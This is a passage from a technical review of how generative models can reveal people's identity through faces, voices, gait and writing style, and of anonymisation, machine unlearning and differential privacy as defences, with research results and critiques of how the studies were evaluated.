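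Ordinary-looking output makes this worse. Among the ten real photographs most similar to an artificial face, Borsukiewicz and colleagues usually found six to eight different people. In most collections, a single person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the faces. Most of the faces therefore resembled several people slightly rather than one person closely. A typical generated walk or opinion column could likewise resemble many people's, and someone who compared it with only one person's could easily mistake the resemblance for imitation.

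### Names attached to faces

Some models can also name a person from a photograph. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, by Webster and Furon, tested CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits a picture and form part of many image generators. Each model was given photographs of about 8,000 people and had to choose among roughly a million names. The most exposed model named about a third of the people with an error rate below 0.5%, using several hundred photographs of each person on average. With ten photographs each, it named about 19%. Other models did much worse at that error rate. Given one photograph of each person, GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024, included the right name among about ten guesses for 53% of people. One CLIP model whose developers had blurred faces in its training data could still name 36% of people at a 5% error rate. That figure fell to 2% when the photographs were cropped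 tightly around the face, so the model was probably also using hair and surroundings.

### Artists' styles

An image model can apply an artist's style to a new subject. If captions often pair an artist's name with pictures in one style, a model can learn to link the two, much as a language model can link a byline to a columnist's phrasing. A user can then ask for a lighthouse in that artist's style. The result may not match any training picture, so Nasr and colleagues' method wouldn't count it. They deliberately used a narrower definition than research on "style copying" does.

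A model can probably imitate an artist much more easily than it can reproduce somebody's walk, because captions often name artists and hardly ever describe how a passer-by moves. But many painters use thick outlines and flat colours, and a model might produce much the same picture from a description of those features, without the artist's name. To show that a model has stored one artist's style, a researcher would need to show that adding the name to the description brings the picture closer to that artist's work. The name of a comparable artist whose work wasn't in the training data should make no such difference.

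## What survives when a face, voice or body is replaced

The attacks on image and video models look for people who appear in the training data. A generator can also expose someone it never trained on, if it takes that person's movement or speech as input and gives it a new face, voice or body. The replacement hides the most obvious clues, so a recogniser has to rely on how the person moves or talks, or on traces of the original that the generator failed to remove. These remaining clues are useful to researchers who want to catch impostors, but a problem for those who want to share footage without identifying anyone.

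### Who is moving the face

A talking-head generator takes a photograph of one person and a video of another, called the driver, and makes the face in the photograph perform the driver's movements. People can use such an avatar of themselves in video calls, but a stranger with one photograph of them can make one too and impersonate them. Deepfake detectors can't tell these uses apart, because both produce synthetic video.

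Avatar fingerprinting is meant to identify the person driving an avatar from how its face moves. The idea has some support from psychology. In 2001 Harold Hill and Alan Johnston found that people could recognise individuals from facial movement alone when it animated a neutral head.

*Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only 64 consecutive frames, about 2.6 seconds of video. A network turns each frame into a grid of numbers describing the face, and the system subtracts each frame's numbers from the next frame's, which cancels whatever stays constant. For example, if the look of a face contributes 10 to one of the numbers and movement adds 1, 3 and 2 over three frames, the values are 11, 13 and 12, and the differences are 2 and −1. A face that contributes 50 and moves the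 same way gives 51, 53 and 52, with the same differences. In real faces, appearance and movement don't add this exactly, since a smile changes a thin face and a round one differently, so some trace of the face can remain.

A second network turns the differences into an embedding. Training is similar to that for speaker verification, except that it groups videos by driver, regardless of the face they show.

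The researchers used NVFAIR, which contains more than 650,000 synthetic videos that three generators made from recordings of 161 people. They tested the system on 35 people who were not in its training data. It had to judge two videos of a face as more alike when the person's own movements drove both than when someone else's movements drove one of them. The table shows how the AUC changed with the input.

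| Input to the system | AUC |
|---|---|
| One still frame | 0.610 |
| 64 frames, no subtraction | 0.649 |
| 64 frames, subtracting the raw pixels | 0.861 |
| 64 frames, subtracting the network's numbers | 0.877 |
| 16 frames, subtracting the network's numbers | 0.813 |
| 128 frames, subtracting the network's numbers | 0.891 |

Without subtraction, the system had all the movement but did barely better than with a still frame. The networks given full-colour video of basketball players failed in a similar way. Subtraction also depends on a suitable network. When the researchers substituted a general-purpose image network about 20 times larger, the AUC fell to 0.547, because that network represents neighbouring frames almost identically and subtracting one from the other leaves very little.

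An older method, which measures distances between points on the face, had an AUC of 0.853 on the same test. The new system also worked on videos from a generator it hadn't trained on, with AUCs from 0.833 to 0.872. But all three generators predate the diffusion models that now produce most synthetic video, and the researchers didn't test drivers who deliberately change how they move.

The recordings may also have made the task easier. NVFAIR draws on two collections of acted emotional speech and a set of video calls, and people probably move differently when they act out anger than when they chat to a colleague. Chapariniya and colleagues cite work by Sahadewa and others, who found that fingerprinting systems can learn to recognise the collection a driver comes from instead of the driver. The overall AUC of 0.877 doesn't show how well the system separates two people from the same collection.

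A driver's identity can leak even before anyone sees a video. Some video-call systems save bandwidth by sending a compact code for pose and expression and drawing the face at the other end. Vahdati and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found they could recognise the driver from these codes.

### Who is speaking through a cloned voice

Voice conversion, the speech counterpart of a talking-head generator, renders a recording of one person in another person's voice, keeping the words and at least some of the rhythm and intonation. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) asked whether a recogniser could identify the original speaker from the converted recording. Doing so could help separate habits of speech from timbre, which ordinary speaker embeddings combine.

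Gerstner converted video-call recordings of 46 people into clones of their own and one another's voices, producing about 95 hours of artificial speech. TitaNet, a standard speaker-verification network, then compared this speech with samples of each person speaking through a clone of their own voice. It accepted other people speaking through that clone and rejected the right person speaking through someone else's. A bank that relied on such a network would be checking how the voice sounds rather than who is controlling it.

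The network did better for some people when their samples included several cloned voices. For others, it was wrong more often than right. Gerstner suggests that the people it recognised have distinctive mannerisms, while the others have very distinctive voices or few mannerisms.

Gerstner then retrained TitaNet on clips from 40 of the speakers, grouping the clips by driver instead of by voice. The retrained network recognised the driver clearly better than the original did on the remaining six people. But Gerstner reports this only as a separate curve for each person, and six people are too few to show how well the method would work for others.

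The retrained network may also be using cues other than mannerisms. Each driver's recordings came from their own video calls, so room noise or the sound of a microphone could identify them if the conversion software didn't remove it. Some of the driver's timbre might also survive conversion, and people may return to favourite topics. Having every driver read the same script in the same room would rule out most of these explanations.

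### Walking in someone else's body

An animation model makes the person in a still picture move the way another person moves. DeAndres-Tame, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Is Visual Realism Enough?*, tested whether a gait recogniser could identify people from the resulting videos. They chose four models that receive movement in different forms. AnimateAnyone and UniAnimate use a flat stick figure, MTVCrafter uses the positions of the joints in three dimensions, and MagicAnimate uses a map of the body's visible surface.

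In an easier test, each model animated pictures of 250 people, each with that person's own walk. The people came from SUSTech1K, a collection of walking videos that was not in the models' training data. A recogniser that uses colour video identified the person in 96% of the real clips and in 76% to 88% of the generated ones. A recogniser that uses skeletons identified the person in 88% of the real clips but in only 14% to 55% of the generated ones. AnimateAnyone preserved people's appearance best, as measured by the colour recogniser, but had the lowest score on skeletons, which measure how people walk.

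The researchers then combined one person's picture with another person's walk. The table gives the percentage of videos for which each recogniser's first choice was the person who supplied the walk, and the percentage for which it was the person in the picture. If the recogniser was choosing among the 250 people, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time.

| Model | Colour: walker | Colour: person pictured | Skeleton: walker | Skeleton: person pictured |
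|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicAnimate | 0.6 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 2.3 |
| AnimateAnyone | 0.2 | 86.1 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| UniAnimate | 0.4 | 72.2 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| MTVCrafter | 0.2 | 73.7 | 1.0 | 7.2 |

The colour recogniser usually identified the person in the picture rather than the person who supplied the walk. The skeleton results suggest that AnimateAnyone and MTVCrafter largely failed to transfer the walk, which might explain the result for those two models. MagicAnimate did transfer part of it, since the skeleton recogniser identified the walker in 22.7% of its videos, but the colour recogniser almost never used it. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues conclude that the colour recogniser, though designed to recognise gait, identifies people mainly by how they look.

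The 22.7% may come partly from the walker's build. MagicAnimate's map of the body's surface shows roughly how tall and broad the walker is, so the model may have copied some of this along with the walk.

The researchers also used a second collection of videos, with more difficult camera angles and changes of clothing. The skeleton recogniser identified the person in only 5.8% of the real clips in this collection, so its low scores on the generated clips are very weak evidence about the models.

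#### Avatars that are meant to be recognisable

Most animation models lose a person's manner by accident, but some developers now try to copy it. *Avatar V* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system from HeyGen, a company that sells talking avatars. Most such systems start from a photograph, but Avatar V starts from a video of the person and can draw on all of it while generating the avatar. HeyGen also trained the model to predict a separate representation of movement, so that it would learn how the person's face and head move as they speak. The developers say the avatars are "behaviorally recognizable".

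Their evaluation doesn't test this claim. A face recogniser gave the avatars an average similarity of 0.840 to the real person, close to the 0.861 for genuine recordings, but this score comes from individual frames and doesn't measure movement. Human raters gave the avatars 4.98 out of 5 for consistency of identity, but they could see the face. The avatars also spoke along to a recording of the real person's speech, so some of the rhythm of their lips and head may have come from it.

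A better test would put the avatar's movements on a neutral face and ask the person's friends, or a fingerprinting system, who it was. The avatars would also need to be identified correctly more often than ones made from a photograph and the same recording, since the speech itself could make an avatar move in a familiar way.

### Replacing everyone in the footage

Hospitals, shops and researchers sometimes want to share video of people without revealing who they are. Blurring faces leaves clothes, build and gait visible, so some newer methods replace each person with an invented one who does the same things.

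*StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to replace people in video. Software extracts each person's pose, and the generator draws someone new in that pose, using the previous frame to keep the new person's appearance steady. Because each frame keeps the original person's pose, much of their walk survives too.

The researchers tested this with a gait recogniser that uses silhouettes. It matched 24.7% of the original clips to the right person, and 13.0% of the anonymised ones. A version trained on a different collection of walks matched 22.4% of the originals and 12.8% of the anonymised clips. Both were therefore right about half as often after anonymisation. Some of the remaining matches may have come from clothing, because the method deliberately preserves coarse features such as the type of garment, and a long coat is visible in a silhouette.

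The recogniser was not a strong attacker, since it got only 24.7% right on the original footage. It was trained on other collections, and one trained on this kind of footage might have identified more people in the anonymised clips.

*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a system that changes people's appearance more thoroughly. It cuts each person out of the video and fills the gap using a generator prompted to show someone of a different age group, build and skin tone, in different clothes. The researchers tested it on 50 clips, each showing a different person. Recognisers had to match one part of an original clip to a later part of its anonymised version, where random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 4.9% for face recognition and from 95.0% to 24.5% for recognition by general appearance. Gait recognition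 fell less, from 83.0% to 42.6%.

Gait probably survived best because MOSAIC is meant to preserve what people are doing. The gap that the generator fills also has the shape of the person's body. When the researchers filled it with plain grey instead of a generated person, the gait recogniser was still right 21.3% of the time.

These percentages may overstate how much of the gait survived, because each person appears in only one clip. A recogniser that matched the camera angle or the activity, such as sitting down to talk, would also find the right clip.

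#### Disguising the walk itself

*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the gait directly, altering a silhouette video until gait recognisers mistake the walker for someone else. The method converts the video into a video generator's internal representation, then adjusts that representation in small steps. At each step, two recognisers measure how much the result resembles the real walker and a chosen target, and the software makes it less like the walker and more like the target. The generator keeps the result looking like a plausible walk.

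The researchers then tested a third recogniser that had not been used in the adjustments. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 15.0%, and it identified the walker as the chosen target 56.7% of the time. The test used 15 walkers and two targets.

Disguising a person's walk can also destroy useful information. The researchers applied the method to videos that doctors could use to screen for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. A program that detects the condition was right for 91.4% of the original videos and 74.2% of the disguised ones. Posture helps identify both the patient and the illness, so it is hard to hide the patient's identity without obscuring signs of the illness.

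### Recognisers that have seen the disguise

None of the recognisers in these anonymisation tests was trained on anonymised footage. A real attacker could train one on such footage, and it might do much better.

Suppose three people have strides of 60, 70 and 80 centimetres, and a program disguises them by adding 25 centimetres to each. The strides become 85, 95 and 105. A recogniser trained only on the original strides matches all three people to the one with the longest stride, so it is right once in three tries, the same as guessing. A recogniser trained on disguised recordings identifies everybody, because the disguise kept the differences between people.

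*MIRAGE* tests an anonymiser for skeleton recordings. In every frame, a network shifts each joint, by about 20 centimetres on average, based on the movement so far. The developers trained the network against recognisers, rewarding it when the recognisers could still identify the action but not the person. They then tested it on 40 people, so a random guess would identify the right person 2.5% of the time.

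One attacker used a recogniser trained on ordinary recordings. A better-prepared attacker had a copy of the anonymiser, ran recordings of known people through it, and trained a new recogniser on the output. The researchers tested other anonymisers the same way. Three of these use motion retargeting, which transfers a movement onto a different person's skeleton. The table gives percentages for one network design, and its last column shows how often a network retrained on the anonymiser's output could still recognise the action.

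| Anonymiser | Person identified, old recogniser | Person identified, retrained recogniser | Action identified after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 75.4 | 89.1 |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 44.3 | 69.4 | 88.7 |
| Retargeting (DMR) | 14.2 | 38.1 | 43.1 |
| Retargeting (PMR) | 7.3 | 24.2 | 19.9 |
| Retargeting (DisentangledTMR) | 22.1 | 12.2 | 55.4 |
| MIRAGE | 10.4 | 43.4 | 83.9 |

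Only PMR looks safer than MIRAGE against the old recogniser, but even a retrained network recognises just a fifth of the actions in PMR's output. Against the retrained recogniser, MIRAGE leaks more than three times as much as DisentangledTMR. Moon and colleagues' method, which adjusts each frame separately, gives almost no protection once the attacker retrains. The strongest attacker against MIRAGE, which used a different network design and trained for longer, identified 49.3% of the clips, compared with 72.8% for the same design on unaltered recordings.

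Networks trained to recognise actions from ordinary recordings also failed on MIRAGE's output, with accuracy falling from 89.1% to 37.0%. The actions were still there, since a retrained network recognised 83.9% of them. The old networks failed because the skeletons no longer looked like the ones they were trained on. Networks trained to identify people from ordinary recordings may have failed for the same reason, so their failure is weak evidence that the identities were gone.

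DisentangledTMR did better against retrained recognisers because it replaces the person's body proportions with someone else's, which removes a clue to identity that MIRAGE only disturbs. But it also loses many of the actions, and it can't work on a live stream because it needs a complete recording and another person's skeleton.

The attacker needed labelled recordings of all 40 people to reach 49.3%. As in the earlier tests on this collection, the recordings showed the same performances from other camera angles, which probably helped the attacker. Results also varied widely from person to person, which the averages don't show. For one old recogniser, the typical person was identifiable in fewer than 2% of clips and the most exposed person in 43.9%. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the twelve old recognisers in this comparison.

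Simon Hanisch and colleagues found in 2024 that studies of anonymised faces and gait often assume an attacker who does not know the data has been anonymised, which makes the protection look better than it is.

#### Virtual reality and speech

Virtual reality needs defences that work in real time, because the headset sends movement data while the person plays. Some of the researchers who identified the Beat Saber players later developed deep motion masking, in which a neural network alters head and hand movements before they leave the device. They first built a recogniser that could identify people despite earlier defences, then tested the new method with users to check that the altered movements were still usable. Pantomime, a method for full-body recordings, uses a pretrained motion model to recreate the movement in a natural-looking form, and the paper reports that this reduced identification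 to 10%. The MIRAGE paper didn't test its retrained attackers against either method, so these results aren't directly comparable with MIRAGE's.

Speech researchers have tested their defences more systematically. The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a recurring competition to disguise a speaker's voice while keeping the words. In the 2024 round, the organisers' standard attacker was trained on disguised speech, so it resembled the retrained recognisers in the MIRAGE study more than the old ones. The organisers then held a separate contest to build better attackers against systems from that round.

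The best entries reduced the equal error rate by between 25% and 44%. If the standard attacker had an error rate of 40% against a disguise, where 50% is guessing, these reductions would lower it to between 22% and 30%. Even a recogniser trained on the disguised output therefore gives only a lower bound on what a disguise leaks, because someone may later build a better recogniser.

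## Removing a person by unlearning

Disguising a recording or video before sharing it does not affect a model that has already trained on a person's writing, voice or movement. Developers can try to undo that training with machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from the EU's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data.

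Ideally, unlearning would produce the model that developers would have got by training from scratch without the data to be removed. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the retrained model.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing the influence of data from a model's weights and suppressing unwanted output. Removal works on items that developers can find in the training data and leave out, but not on a pattern that the model learned from many items at once. For example, a developer could leave out every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, and the new model might still draw something that looks like him by combining what it learned from other pictures.

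Someone who wants a model to unlearn an essay can hand over the essay, but their style is a pattern that runs through everything they have written, including posts under old pseudonyms and passages that other people have quoted. It also overlaps with other people's styles. A columnist may favour short sentences, rhetorical questions and the word "upon", and thousands of other writers share each of these habits. If a developer deletes her columns and retrains, the new model will still learn each habit from other writers and will mainly lack the connection between her name and that combination of habits. The developer therefore has to decide whether the model should stop writing such sentences, which would affect other writers, or only stop connecting them with her.

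### Training a speech model not to copy a voice

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the first unlearning method for speech models that clone a voice from a sample. They used VoiceBox, which learns to fill gaps in a recording from the transcript and the surrounding sound. It can therefore speak any text in the voice of a three-second sample. Without a sample, its voice depends on the random noise it starts from.

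Their method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses that arbitrary voice as a target:

1. Take a recording by someone who has opted out, with its transcript.
2. Give only the transcript to a frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", which speaks it in a random voice.
3. Give the recording and the transcript to the model that is to change, and adjust its weights so that its output moves towards the teacher's.
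4. For everyone else's recordings, continue the ordinary training, so that the model still copies the voice it receives.

The researchers wanted random voices because someone could reverse a fixed change, such as a higher pitch, and get the original voice back.

The researchers trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people, then chose ten of these people for the model to forget. They had about 20 minutes of audio from each of the ten and kept five minutes of it for testing. To check that the model could still clone other voices, they used people from outside the training data. The table gives the average similarity between the sample and the generated voice, and the percentage of words a transcription program got wrong in the speech generated for the forgotten speakers.

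| Model | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 |
| Trained to differ from the original's output for the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 |
| Trained to answer with another person's real recording | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 |

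For comparison, real recordings of one person had an average similarity of 0.66. Recordings of different people averaged 0.09, with the middle half of those scores between 0.02 and 0.17, so the new voices for forgotten speakers were about as far from the originals as strangers' voices are. Twenty-five listeners also found the new voices dissimilar, rating them 1.28 for similarity on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.44 for the original model's copies of the same speakers.

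The method also had little effect on other speakers who sounded rather like one of the ten, lowering their average similarity only from 0.637 to 0.622. It worked for a speaker from outside the training data too, where similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186.

#### How random the new voice is

Kim and colleagues introduced a score for randomness, spk-ZRF. For each test sentence, they compared the voice that the changed model produced from the sample with the voice that the original model produced without one. A speaker-recognition network turned each voice into an embedding, and they rescaled the embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1, like a set of probabilities. They then measured how far apart the two sets, p and q, were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

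JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m is the average of p and q

The score is 1 minus the average divergence, so identical voices would score 1. If each embedding had only two numbers, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), then m would be (0.7, 0.3), the divergence would be about 0.15 with base-2 logarithms, and the score would be 0.85.

The score for forgotten speakers rose from 0.846 to 0.871, and the score for other speakers stayed at 0.857. The rise is small, given that the original model already scored that high while copying the forgotten speakers faithfully. A high score also can't prove that the voices vary. A model that always used one average voice could score well, because an average voice is never very far from a random one. A plot of the generated voices is better evidence, since the voices for different forgotten speakers were thoroughly mixed.

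### From deletion to refusal

The retrained model met the usual definition of unlearning perfectly, because it had never trained on the ten people. It still copied their voices almost as well as the original did, because it could clone them from a three-second sample, as it could any stranger. Training on their recordings had probably raised the score only from 0.687 to 0.708. Membership tests on voices similarly found that memorization improved imitation only slightly.

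A model that can clone a voice from a sample can therefore still imitate someone after their training data is deleted. A developer who wants to protect that person has to make the model refuse to imitate them, which counts as suppression in Bogen and colleagues' terms. To refuse, the system must recognise that a sample comes from that person. After teacher-guided unlearning, the weights must contain some way to tell the ten forgotten voices from everyone else's, which a model never trained on those voices would not need.

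#### Changing activations during generation

TruS, built by Lee and colleagues, achieves this refusal without any training. While F5-TTS generates speech, TruS changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The researchers first ran the model on recordings of 30 people who had not opted out and averaged the activations at each layer and step. For someone who has opted out, TruS subtracts this average from that person's activations. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction S that represents what is distinctive about the voice.

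While the model generates speech, TruS replaces the activation X with X − 1.2(X · S)S, where S is the person's direction. If X has a component of 10 along S, TruS subtracts 12 and leaves −2. The part of X at right angles to S stays the same, which is meant to preserve the words and the emotion. TruS skips the layers and steps where the person's activations are already close to the average.

Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. In a test with emotional speech, the emotion came through almost unchanged. But much of the resemblance may remain. Another method that Lee and colleagues tested on the same model and scale reduced similarity to 0.106, although it ruined the model's ability to clone other people's voices. The researchers didn't report how similar strangers are on this scale or ask listeners to judge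 the voices.

Kim and colleagues had also protected a speaker from outside the training data, so the clearer advantage of TruS is that it needs less computation. When Lee and colleagues applied teacher-guided unlearning to F5-TTS, it took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered similarity only to 0.510. It also weakened the cloning of other voices, from 0.678 to 0.549. Kim and colleagues' much better results may therefore depend on the model they used.

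#### Longer lists of people

Kim and colleagues found little difference between forgetting one person and forgetting ten. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried forgetting up to 100 people with a different model, StyleTTS2. They trained it to respond to a forgotten speaker's sample in the voice of someone else, chosen at random. They used the AUC to measure how well the similarity between its output and the sample separated forgotten speakers from others, whom the model should still copy. The best AUC was 0.95 for one person, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100, where 0.5 would mean that the model copied forgotten speakers as faithfully as anyone else. People in the training data were harder to suppress than people outside it.

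The researchers also checked whether each new voice resembled anyone else on the list, and usually found a very close match. They treat this as leakage, but it mostly reflects chance resemblance, as it did with synthetic faces, because nearly any voice will sound like one of 100 people to this recogniser. A perfect filter, which always substituted the voice of someone not on the list, scored just as badly, with an average closest match of 0.94 for 100 people.

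A filter that used speaker recognition to spot forgotten speakers failed differently, apparently by replacing almost everyone's sample, since similarity for people who should have been unaffected fell from 0.87 to 0.63. TruS would face the same difficulty in use because it depends on identifying the speaker in each sample. Lee and colleagues assumed that the speaker would always be known.

### What the operator has to keep

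To opt out of voice imitation, a person has to give the operator information about their voice. Teacher-guided unlearning needs recordings, about 15 minutes per person in the main experiment. The operator can delete them afterwards, but will probably need them again for the next version of the model. TruS needs only one recording, but the operator has to keep an embedding of every person who has opted out for as long as the protection lasts. These embeddings form a database of voiceprints, and someone who had never given the operator a recording would have to supply one to be protected.

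The Turkish speech system in *Alania-2* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps no list of people who object. It therefore holds no information about them, but it also can't recognise them. Users must state that they have the speaker's consent, and the system stores that statement with the cloned voice. It never stores speaker embeddings, and it deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. For higher-quality clones, the speaker must also read a text live. Quick clones have no such check, so a user who lies about consent can clone anyone.

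Unlearning can also expose the people it is meant to protect. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that an edited image model can reveal which people or other concepts its provider removed. Similarly, if a speech model copies everyone else's voice but responds to one person's sample with a random voice, it reveals that this person opted out.

### Speech recognition

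Removing a person's influence makes more sense when a model isn't meant to imitate people. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns speech into text, which doesn't need to know who is speaking. The researchers fine-tuned it on recordings of 100 people and tried to remove the influence of five of them. They trained a small network to recognise speakers from the numbers inside one of the model's layers, and found the centre of the cluster that each of the five speakers' recordings formed. They then adjusted the model to push each speaker's recordings away from that centre while it continued to learn from everyone else's.

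The test used recordings the model had never trained on from the five people, so it measured whether the model retained information about their voices rather than about particular recordings. A new classifier used the model's internal numbers to predict whether each recording came from someone in the training data. It classified 60.1% of the recordings as coming from training speakers for the original model, 52.7% for a model retrained without the five, and 52.6% for the unlearned model. The unlearned model still transcribed these speakers accurately.

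Some rival methods pushed the figure below 50%, to 47.6% or 43.0%. This is not a better result, because it means the model treated these people differently from strangers, which is also a trace. Unlearning also seems to have made things worse for the people who stayed. The classifier recognised 70.4% of their recordings before the five left and 74.8% afterwards, compared with 69.8% for the retrained model. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because they come from only five forgotten speakers and a very simple classifier.

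### Movement

Researchers have removed certain kinds of movement from generative models, but nobody appears to have published a method for removing one person's way of moving. In *Human Motion Unlearning*, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models that turn text into movement from producing violent actions. These models represent a movement as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, roughly as a language model represents a sentence as tokens. The researchers counted how many violent and how many harmless clips contained each code, then replaced the codes most typical of violent clips with harmless ones.

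The edited model was compared with a model retrained without violent clips. The test measured the distance between real violent movements and those generated when a prompt asked for violence. On one collection, this distance was 1.0 for the original model, 13.6 for the retrained one and 12.4 for the edited one, so the method came close to its target. On a larger collection, the figures were 2.0, 8.4 and 2.2, so the edit changed very little.

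The method depends on captions that contain words such as "kick" or "punch", and captions seldom name the person walking. Even if they did, all walkers probably share much the same codes in slightly different proportions, so replacing those codes would damage walking in general. *Walk Like This* (2026) describes a generator that takes a walking style from 120 frames of an example video. If such systems learn to copy individuals accurately, they could clone someone's walk from a sample even after that person's clips were deleted from the training data.

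### Faces and artists

Removal is easier to specify for image models because users ask for famous people and artists by name. A developer can edit the model so that a name no longer produces the usual face or style. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) trains on varied prompts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill smiling" or "an art of a fox in the style of Van Gogh", so that the removal doesn't depend on one wording.

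Removing one person can damage a model's pictures of other people, because faces have so much in common. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that removing Bruce Lee with an earlier method shifted the model's pictures of Tom Cruise by 13.1 on a standard measure of distance between sets of images. The paper's new method reduced the shift to 5.9 and removed Lee more completely.

Tests of removal tend to use famous people. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) removes 100 celebrities at once, chosen from a group of 200 whose generated portraits are reliably recognised by a ready-made celebrity detector. A private person's name isn't well known in the captions, and there is no such detector to confirm that their face has been removed. Removing an artist's name also doesn't stop users from describing the style.

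*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes between making a concept less likely to appear and disrupting the guidance that leads the model to it. Lu and colleagues consider it unclear how thoroughly existing methods erase concepts. Researchers have often recovered concepts supposedly removed from image models.

### An author's way of writing

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tried to make a language model forget how particular authors write. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on about 480 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into modern Dutch or English. Each passage answered a request for a scene in the author's style. They chose about 130 passages to forget, covering all the books of some authors and only certain books of others. The unlearning method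 trains the model to make these passages less likely while keeping its behaviour on the rest stable.

Another language model scored each output for similarity to the original passage, from 0 to 1. Unlearning eliminated exact copying of the forgotten passages. Scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from about 1.0 to between 0.25 and 0.35, still above the averages before any fine-tuning, which were 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that traces of style survive after the wording has gone. Unlearning also reduced exact copying of works that the model was meant to keep, from 100% to 55% for the English model.

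The remaining style is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than it looks. The researchers compared the unlearned model with one trained on none of the Dutch books, not with one trained only on the books to be kept. A model trained only on those books might also score 0.25, since they come from the same period and some are by the same authors. The researchers also gave the unlearned model more detailed prompts than the original, which alone would raise the similarity. AI models also translated the books, so much of the phrasing came from those models.

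Standard tests can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. Scharrenberg and Sun cite Jia and colleagues, who found that a model can pass a test on the removed text while still reproducing material derived from it, such as fan fiction. Similarly, parodies of a well-known columnist could preserve her style in a model after her own columns are removed.

### A test for unlearned style

Kim, Lee, Lertpetchpun and their colleagues all measured success with existing speaker recognisers. As with anonymised recordings, a recogniser retrained on the new output might identify people whom the old ones miss. Small but consistent differences would be enough for this. The forgotten speakers' new voices had an average similarity of 0.169 to the originals, compared with 0.09 for strangers.

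An honest evaluation would therefore train a new recogniser on the unlearned model's own output:

1. Collect recordings or texts by the forgotten people that the developer didn't use for the unlearning.
2. Have the unlearned model produce many outputs for each person, using a sample or a name, with the same words or assigned subjects for everybody.
3. Train a recogniser on some of these outputs to tell which person each one was for.
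4. Test it on the rest, with different words or subjects.

With ten forgotten speakers, guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the new recogniser is right 40% of the time, the outputs still carry something specific to each person, even if none sounds like the original speaker. For a model meant to refuse imitation, the target is 10%. For a language model that should behave as if it had never read an author, the target is the score a model retrained without that author's work gets on the same test. A score well below that would also be a failure, because it would show that the developer had singled out the author.

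## What differential privacy can and cannot protect

Differential privacy sets a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much a model can learn from any one unit of data during training, whereas unlearning tries to remove a person from a model that has already learned from them. How well differential privacy protects style depends on what counts as a unit, because people's habits appear in everything they write or record.

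### The guarantee

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one privacy unit, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains Anna's data and D′ is the same dataset without it. S could be the set of models that imitate her well, or the set that a test would identify as trained on her data. Under differential privacy, the probability that training produces a model in S is at most e^ε times higher with Anna's data than without it, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

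The formula limits how often a membership test can succeed. Suppose a test wrongly reports Anna's presence for 1% of the models trained without her. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the test can detect her in at most e¹ × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the models trained with her. Cai and colleagues' voice test caught 85% of training speakers at that rate of false alarms, which would be impossible if their model had a per-speaker guarantee with ε below about 4.4. Once ε passes 4.6, the limit exceeds 100%, so the formula barely constrains a test with that many false alarms.

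The limit holds no matter what anyone later does with the finished model, because further analysis can't add information about the training data. This is an advantage over the anonymisation methods that failed when an attacker trained a new recogniser on their output.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing the ordinary training method. At each step, the software does the following:

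1. It picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it computes a gradient, the list of small weight changes that would most improve the model's predictions on that example.
3. It shortens ("clips") any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, C.
4. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the size of the batch and adjusts the weights.

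For example, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5, so a limit of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The limit caps how much any one example, however unusual, can change the weights in one step, and the noise helps to hide that change. The developers calculate the total ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

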